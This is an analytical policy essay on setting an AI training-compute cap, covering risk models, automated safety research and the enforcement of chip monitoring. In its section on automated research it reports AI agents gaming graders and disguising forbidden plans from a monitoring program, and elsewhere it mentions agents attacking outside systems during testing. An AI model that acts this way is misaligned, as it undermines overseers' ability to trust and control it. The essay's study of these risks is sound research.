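A strict training cap slows development at a stage when Bostrom expects an extra year to improve safety less than it would once the system is built. If he is right, that is a serious argument against a low cap. But his plan only works if developers can study a finished superintelligence without losing control of it, and if someone can make them all pause at that point. The breaches of 2026 happened during testing, with much weaker systems. Bostrom notes that a developer can pause alone only while it is ahead, and that the current leaders are at most a few months apart.

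He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and it treats the launch date as something one person could choose, when a badly run pause might do more harm than good.

### Whose lives count, and who agreed

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks counting only people alive today is far too convenient. He calls this restriction a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom reach reckless conclusions and then disown them. The restriction does determine the result, since Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counted future people and favoured even very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

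Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what living people want, since many care about future generations for their own sake. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to back this up, but Bostrom makes the related point that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. One of Bostrom's models accounts for this by giving later years less value, and it recommends somewhat longer delays.

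Haggstrom's other complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Surgery is a poor comparison here because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused.

Another objection builds on Bostrom's point that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everybody does. The simplest model would then justify killing just under 97% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have children and the gamble probably leaves nobody.

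A defender can reply that deliberately killing people is different from taking a shared risk, and that the massacre would benefit a few people and kill billions. The model also calculates only when average life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. That reply is fair, but it means the parties can't use the 97% figure as a tolerable level of risk when they choose a cap.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

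In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

Suppose, as a simple case, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth gained so far. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% of a year's consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so the planner should stop when v reaches 10%/1%, or 10.

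If v starts at 6 and utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, v increases by 0.1 each year, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until v reaches 10, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With the stronger risk aversion that Weitzman thought plausible (η = 2), rich people gain little from more consumption and have a great deal to lose, so v reaches 10 after only about four and a half years and the total risk is around 4%.

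Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Unlike extra goods, extra years of life keep their value as people get richer. Coey (2026) applies the same idea to AI, using earlier work by Hall and Jones on health spending. Coey also notes that the risk of death rises exponentially with age, so even slowing that rise would add many years of life.

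The parties to a cap therefore shouldn't automatically count a trillion dollars of extra consumption the same as a trillion dollars' worth of extra life. The case for a higher cap would be much stronger if safe models below the danger point could slow ageing than if they mainly made people richer.

### Patients nobody can name

The losses from a low cap are hard to see. If a cap delays a cancer drug by two years, nobody can say which of the patients who died in the meantime the drug would have saved, and their relatives will blame the disease rather than the cap. Researchers may never learn what they would have found with a larger model. The parties to the agreement will still hear about some of these losses, because companies that want to train larger models have a financial interest in describing the benefits.

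Drug regulators have the same difficulty. When they approve a useless drug, the patients it harms can be identified, but when they reject a good one, nobody can tell which patients it would have helped. American regulators usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what the limit should be by weighing the side effects of useless drugs against the harm a disease does when patients go without an effective one.

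The best limit depended on the disease. It was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. The critical fractile is based on the same reasoning.

The comparison has limits, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug and learn from the patients who took it, but neither is possible after an irreversible catastrophe. Terrible diseases alone also don't justify raising the cap for everyone. The parties could instead be more generous with exceptions for specialised medical systems, where the benefit is largest and inspectors can supervise the run. A public record of refused requests, with the expected benefit of each, would give the parties better evidence at the next review.

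## Checking what a strict cap does to safety research and defences

A cap that is too low might stop research that would have made AI safer. If so, *a* (the loss for each factor of ten by which the cap is too low) has to include the added risk of a later catastrophe.

If setting the cap too low makes a later catastrophe even slightly more likely, the best cap is higher. In the invented normal distribution from the earlier sections, a loss ratio of 1,000 puts the best cap at 10^22 FLOP. If each factor of ten by which the cap is too low also adds one percentage point to the chance of a later catastrophe, the loss for each factor of ten rises from a to a + 0.01L, or 11a. The loss ratio then falls from 1,000 to 91, and the best cap rises to 10^23.2 FLOP. The ratio also can't exceed 100, however large L is, because a larger L now increases the loss from both errors. People who put an enormous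 value on avoiding extinction therefore have a particular reason to ask how a cap affects safety research.

A lower cap could instead make a later catastrophe less likely, and so reduce *a*, if the years under it give researchers time to solve problems.

People who worry about strict caps claim that some failures appear only in large models, that stronger models are better at safety research, and that stronger models help people defend computer networks and stop epidemics. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

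### Failures that small models may not have

If a dangerous behaviour appears only in models above a certain size, researchers with only smaller models can't study it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, raise this concern about their own experiments at Anthropic. They write that some failures have no benchmarks because the failures are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. Others may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. They offer this as a possibility rather than a result.

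Their experiments do show that fixes for known failures can carry over to somewhat larger models. They developed training methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Training a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times the compute if the training data grow in proportion, so this result covers little more than one of the three orders of magnitude that the proposed caps span.

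Researchers could keep studying the large models that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves in use. They couldn't study how models larger than any built so far fail, but the cap would also prevent anyone from deploying such models. Not knowing how they fail becomes dangerous when the parties raise the cap enough to allow them. The parties could limit the damage by raising the cap in small steps and testing at each one, although that would slow the return to normal development.

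### Automated safety research

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from the same study, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the model on test questions the agents never saw and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor blocked attempts to copy answers from a stronger model.

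For all ten failures, the agents found methods that also worked on a benchmark they hadn't been trying to improve. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers' proposals closed 20%. But those figures compare the agents' best methods with typical human ones, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. The researchers also had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since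 an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on a more open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers closed 23% in seven days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak with little human help.

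These results show that current models are useful for safety research. They provide much less evidence about whether stronger models would be more useful, because the main comparisons are with people rather than with weaker models. Stronger models would probably help more, but these results don't show how much more.

One result suggests that weaker models may be enough for some of the work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capability index against 158 for the early version. In 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, reached 72%. However, the difference in capability between Sonnet 5 and the early version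 is small, and the test measured only those ten failures.

A strict cap would leave room for this type of research. Half an hour on one H200 is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, if the chip runs at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in total. That is less than a third of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold for a single run. The agents run on a frontier model, but that model already exists, and running it doesn't count as training.

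The treaty's limits on research might do more harm than its cap. Research on training models to be more honest is also research on how to train models, so inspectors could stop it if they read a ban on better training methods broadly.

Current agents also can't be trusted with some safety work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, so a mistaken method would show up as a poor score. Other problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, have no such test, so errors could go unnoticed. The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic has separately found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

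This weakens the case for raising the cap to get better AI researchers. A stronger AI researcher would help people most on the problems they understand least, but those are also the problems where they would find it hardest to tell good work from sabotage.

### Defenders and attackers

Stronger models can also find and repair weaknesses in software. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI is already superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity and that its capabilities there double every five months. At that rate, a two-year freeze would give up a 28-fold improvement. Attackers would lose it too, so we can't tell from the doubling time whether a freeze would help attackers or defenders.

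Defenders gain most when a developer restricts a new model to them at first. They can use it to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers have anything comparable. The benefit depends on whether the repairs reach users before attackers catch up. A cloud company may update its software in days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. Defenders also lose their lead if the restriction fails, either because somebody steals the model or because it attacks outside systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

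A cap could preserve such a lead for a while. Suppose defenders have a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, its weights are secure, and new training runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, attackers who train their own model need about two years to match it. With a cap of 10^23 FLOP, they need about three. The lower cap gives defenders more time to repair their systems, but only if attackers obey it. If an attacker secretly trained a much larger model, defenders would have only their old models to use against it.

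The same reasoning is less reassuring in biology. A model might help to design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. It is therefore risky to count on new models to strengthen defence faster than attack, and defenders should often spend money on the slow steps. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruptions. Many useful precautions, such as stockpiling masks and improving ventilation, need no new frontier model and work whatever model the attacker used.

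### Gan's model: learn first, develop later

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a precise version of the claim that time itself helps. It models a single AI lab going through an 18-month takeoff, from automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. The AI Futures Project assigned this takeoff a 75% risk. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

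Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and identifies two sources of it. State hazard is the danger of operating a model, which builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so delay helps only if researchers learn something in the meantime.

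What they learn adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers. The hazard in a given month is

(h + k × g) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model before any protection, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and g is the capability gained that month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk means that H is about 1.39.

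At the usual 5% share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the lab puts all its compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can meet two conditions. The combined monthly hazard from three companies must stay below about 5%, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late, because a rival country could otherwise take the lead. Before any protection, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, and it also has to develop its models in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy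 can meet both conditions.

In the policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the lab pauses capability development for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. After that year it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original development path, one year late, with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get no compute until month 30. In a less demanding version, the lab learns for 7.5 months and then leaves customers 39% of the compute.

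| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | as assumed | 75% | none | none |
| Learn for a year, spare compute to safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% | all |
| Learn for a year, spare compute to safety | as assumed | 2% | 13% | all |
| Learn for 7.5 months, some compute to customers | as assumed | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

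The five-year loss is small because most of the value arrives late, when the lab has far more compute and better models. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as two years. The 13% figure would mislead a company that had to survive two years without revenue. But the calculation also leaves out the services that people would lose in a catastrophe, so it overstates the loss from going slowly.

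### When another month stops helping

A month's delay adds an amount m to safety knowledge, which removes roughly that fraction of A, the hazard still to come. Meanwhile, people remain exposed to the current model at a monthly hazard of w. The delay therefore reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w

At the start of the takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. As development continues, A shrinks because fewer dangerous steps remain, and w grows because the current model is more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the value of a month's delay turns negative at month 15.9 of 18. It stays positive until month 16.7 if the lab moves its compute for capability research to safety during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if all the compute goes to customers.

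The formula also shows how much a cap would have to damage safety research before delay increased the risk. At the start, another month of delay still helps if research that month is only 2% as productive as Gan assumes. By month 15.9, research has to be as productive as Gan assumes for another month to help. The next table applies Gan's equations to a one-year pause at the start, with the lab's compute frozen and research back to normal afterwards. Without a pause, the risk is 75%.

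| Productivity of safety research during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| None | 76% |

A pause that halves the productivity of safety research loses about half its benefit but is still much better than no pause. The pause becomes harmful only if it stops safety research almost completely.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead places more value on a slowdown late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs could help with alignment and governance. Gan tests the second claim about safety research, that stronger models do it better, by letting research become three times as productive by the end. A one-year pause is still best at the start. The best date moves to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learn on early models also stops being useful for later ones. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 lowers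 the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately.

The numbers in this scenario are judgements. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk falls from 75% to about 40% if the government limits each company's risk. Gan assumes that those limits work like a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to explain the drop. The belief that a year of research helps a great deal is therefore an input to the model, so the model's results can't be evidence for it.

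Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's benchmarks don't measure this either, since closing 85% of the deception gap in a small model doesn't necessarily make a loss of control less likely by 85%, or by any known amount. If research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful. In one of Gan's examples, a lab cuts capability research to 7.7% of its compute, raises safety research to 25%, and learns nothing. The risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer with dangerous models.

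A training cap would also differ from Gan's pause in that it might last much longer than a year and might begin years before any AI model can automate software engineering. Researchers would then have weaker tools, but the AI models would probably be less dangerous to operate. Gan's model supports an early delay over a late one if safety research works, but it doesn't show whether the parties should choose 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

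### Protecting safety work without raising the cap

The obvious remedy is to exempt safety research from the cap, but a company could easily abuse the exemption by training a more capable model and describing it as a safety experiment. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate them because the company knows far more about its own work than they do. Automated researchers may make this harder. In eight of the cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues found, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program reviewing it.

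The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of any work that they count towards a required minimum of safety compute, to avoid judging what counts as safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for the research and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it all on capability, and could later rise to 25%. However, companies might keep their best code out of the experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models.

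Publishing the research wouldn't make it safe to exempt a training run from the cap. The cap exists because a large enough model may be dangerous whatever its developer intended, and publishing the methods would help others build one. The parties could grant exemptions generously for studying and adjusting existing models while staying strict about new training runs above the cap. The draft treaty already allows 10^23 FLOP for further training of an old model, tens of thousands of times more than one of Anthropic's half-hour experiments used.

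Access to existing models may matter more than exemptions. A treaty can allow people to keep using a model without requiring its owner to let outsiders examine it. If only the company that trained a model can see its weights, most researchers won't benefit from the model remaining legal. The parties could require secure access for approved safety researchers, though this would increase the risk of theft.

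Companies can also move compute from capability research to safety work and customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while customers receive 51%. The company would log each job on its chips, including who ran it and which code and data it used. Human and AI reviewers would classify the jobs. The company would then publish the totals for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

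Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This closes the loophole that a simple exemption for safety research would leave. But if most safety research also improves capability, as the AI Futures Project expects, the rule would make useful safety work share the smaller capability budget. In their example of a company without pacing, research with minimal effects on capability takes only 4% of compute.

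They think the basic audit would not catch a company determined to cheat, for instance by using chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 20% allowance could be using 26%.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new model. If customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, and most of the safety work happens early, a full-speed risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. In Gan's scenario, taking compute from capability research causes smaller losses when a lab already devotes more than about 64% of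 its compute to that research. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that capability research is the better source. But that figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

Gan also finds that a regulator adds little risk by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research is, at most 0.15 percentage points in the cases tested at that budget. Not knowing whether safety work also advances capability can add 5.9 points. A regulator with limited resources may therefore gain more from auditing safety work for its effects on capability than from trying to measure its productivity precisely.

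Moving compute changes how fast a company can train a large model, but it doesn't limit the model's size. With a fifth of its 100,000 H100s, a company would need about 20 months instead of four to reach 10^27 FLOP. But it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours, so a strict cap would still need limits on individual training runs.

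## Costing enforcement at each cap level

Anyone who wants to exceed a cap in secret needs enough chips to finish the training run in a reasonable time, and somewhere to put them. Breaking a lower cap takes fewer chips, and a smaller cluster can be hidden in many more buildings. A lower cap therefore costs more to enforce, and below some level inspectors can't be confident of finding violators however much they spend.

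### The size of a violation

The number of chips that a run needs is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the training compute, s is the peak speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is its length in seconds. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. In 90 days at full use it would perform about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 130 H100s.

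The table repeats this for each proposed cap. It assumes an H100 costs about $31,000, its 2025 price according to Scher and colleagues, and that a facility draws about a kilowatt per chip. The data-centre counts in the first and third rows are Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates for facilities above 0.1 and 10 megawatts (MW). They give no count for 1 MW, so the second row shows the range that Koopmanschap and Barten infer from those two estimates.

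| Cap | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Power | Data centres worldwide of at least about this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | $4 million | 0.13 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | $40 million | 1.3 MW | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | $400 million | 13 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | $4 billion | 130 MW | no estimate |

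The table's chip counts assume 16-bit numbers and full utilization, which no real run achieves. At 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, every count doubles. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a run using them at 50% utilization needs the same number of chips as the table shows. A less skilled violator who used 16-bit numbers and achieved 40% utilization would need 2.5 times as many.

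Patience has the opposite effect. Over a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 32 chips, and over two years it takes 16.

### Known sites, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that only the search for hidden chips stops working as the cap falls.

At a known site, inspectors can monitor the chips with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features in the chips. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power to the building. Because inspectors watch every chip, monitoring works about as well when a violation takes 130 chips as when it takes 130,000. But it costs more at a lower cap, since more owners have enough chips to break the rules.

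New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Under a lower cap, a violator would need to steal fewer chips, but there is no cluster size at which tracking stops working. Secret factories might become practical if a violation needed only a few simple chips, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

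Hidden chips are different because inspectors don't know they exist. The smaller a hidden cluster is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more buildings inspectors have to check. If tracking of new chips works, however, inspectors have to do this search only once, at the start of the agreement, because nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards.

This analysis covers only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a government refused to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, the monitoring of known sites could fail first.

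### What a search can find

A data centre can be identified from the air mainly by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a facility stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

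Electricity records show the same pattern. A power company can see a steady load of 10 MW, but factories and cryptocurrency mines draw as much. A load of 0.1 MW is common among medium-sized businesses, and the United States has millions of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Based on the table, inspectors could just detect a violation of a 10^26 FLOP cap, but a violation of a 10^25 FLOP cap would be well beyond their ability to detect.

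The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four cases are too few to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do much better than a public program.

Other open-source work gives less reason for confidence, because finding a 10 MW facility is harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from news reports, permits and satellite images, warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of its written sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch also thinks that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

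Investigators can use sales records to trace chips without relying on photographs. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it had located the facilities housing just 15% of the total. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

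They treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a cluster that size could perform almost 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so the sales records alone can't rule out a violation of even the loosest proposed cap. Nobody is likely to have gathered all the missing chips in one place, but a violator would need only about an eighth of them to reach 10^27 FLOP.

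An owner can make a facility harder to find by generating electricity on site, which keeps it out of the power company's records, or by building underground. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

A violator could also split a 10^26 FLOP run across ten sites with about 1,300 chips each, so inspectors would have to find clusters as small as those that could break a 10^25 FLOP cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips rather than buildings for this reason. Records of who has held each chip would still help if the violator used many small sites, and so would whistleblowers, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

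Enforcement takes more work as it extends to smaller clusters. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100, and 16 in the second year. Satellites help with the large sites. For the smallest, governments would depend on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

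### The dispute over 16 H100s

People disagree about whether the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored sites is too low. One objection is that a limit of 64 might be strict enough. The largest training runs took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would need about 2,000 years to match that. Even if better methods made training ten times more efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years.

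The draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26. With 8-bit numbers, 64 chips could reach the cap in about six months, while 16 would take two years. The choice between 16 and 64 chips therefore depends on whether the parties want to prevent runs as large as today's largest or runs hundreds of times smaller.

Another objection is that governments couldn't enforce a limit of 16 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor compliance reliably, and hopes that somebody would notice a run that lasted an unprecedented two years. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, but say the limit might have to fall to 8. A limit that low would work mainly because most owners obey the law.

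A higher cap allows a higher site limit, which is the number of chips a site can hold without being monitored. If the parties want an unmonitored cluster to need two years to reach the cap, the limit is 16 H100s for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 160 for 10^25, 1,600 for 10^26 and 16,000 for 10^27. Sixteen hundred H100s cost about $50 million, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP could exempt most universities and small companies from monitoring. A higher cap would reduce the monitoring effort only if the parties also raised the site limit and small sites couldn't easily work together.

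### What lawful users would have to accept

Most people who dealt with inspectors would have no intention of building a dangerous model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Owners couldn't throw away a broken chip until inspectors had certified its destruction. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

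Waiting for approval burdens small projects more than large ones. A run at the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s. If inspectors needed two weeks to review the code and data, the project would take three times as long. The same review would add little to a run that lasts four months.

These burdens depend on the monitoring threshold at least as much as on the cap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system that would initially require notice only of large training runs, to spare smaller organisations. The parties could combine a strict cap with a monitoring threshold just below it, but they would then learn less about what people can achieve with small runs.

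Inspectors might also see trade secrets. The draft lets them examine training code and data under supervision but forbids them to take any data away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations, but both sides would have to trust that system. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors rerun part of a company's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They think most such methods need years of research first. For security mechanisms built into the hardware, the UN board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

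The secrets exposed to inspectors could be less valuable under a low cap than under a high one. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a leading company might have to show a rival country's inspectors how it trains its best new model. Under the draft's cap of 10^24, monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so the code should reveal little new. The data could still be sensitive, particularly if they included medical or banking records.

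Limits on research would intrude the most on individuals. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including auditors stationed at AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, lie detectors and the review of papers before publication. Some have precedents, such as the resident government inspectors that American nuclear power plants have had since 1978.

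Even this might not be enough, because useful research can take very little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. The parties would need research limits at any cap level, since better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A lower cap may allow looser research limits, because it leaves more room for progress that inspectors miss.

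### What inspection adds to the calculation

Nobody has published a budget for enforcement at different cap levels, so these figures are rough. If inspecting a data centre costs $1 million a year, enough for perhaps five staff, covering every site above 10 MW would cost $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion a year, and covering those above 0.1 MW $10 billion to $30 billion. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would then add at most about $15 billion a year for each factor of ten. Many of these sites have no AI chips and would need only one visit, but Pilz and Heim probably missed other sites.

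The parties pay for inspections whether or not the danger point lies above the cap. If e is the extra cost of enforcement for each factor of ten by which they lower it, the balance condition for the best cap becomes

L × f = a × (1 − F) + e

The lowest earlier growth estimate gave an *a* of $500 billion, so an *e* of $15 billion is 3% of *a*. With the invented normal distribution and a loss ratio of 100, adding this cost raises the best cap by only about 4%. *e* would have to be about 3.4 times *a*, or $1.7 trillion a year, to raise the best cap tenfold.

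Inspectors' wages are therefore a poor reason to choose a higher cap. Delays, lost privacy and exposed secrets would add to e, but nobody has estimated how much. The stronger argument for a higher cap is that detection at 10^24 FLOP may be unreliable however much is spent on it.

### The nuclear-test threshold

Arms-control negotiators have also had to choose between the limit they wanted and one they could check. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, according to Scher and colleagues. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

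Seismologists could detect explosions far smaller than 150 kilotons and tell them apart from earthquakes. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* explains that estimating their size was the contentious step. The formula for converting the strength of a tremor into kilotons came from American and French tests, and the rock at Soviet sites could be different. Critics accused the Soviet Union of violations and complained that the United States had signed before it had secure ways to check compliance, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Later statistical studies found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

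The Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification, then began negotiating new inspection rules in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, following what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as successful joint verification experiments. A compute cap could lead to similar disputes about measurement, such as how to count 8-bit operations. The draft treaty tries to prevent that dispute by using whichever count is higher.

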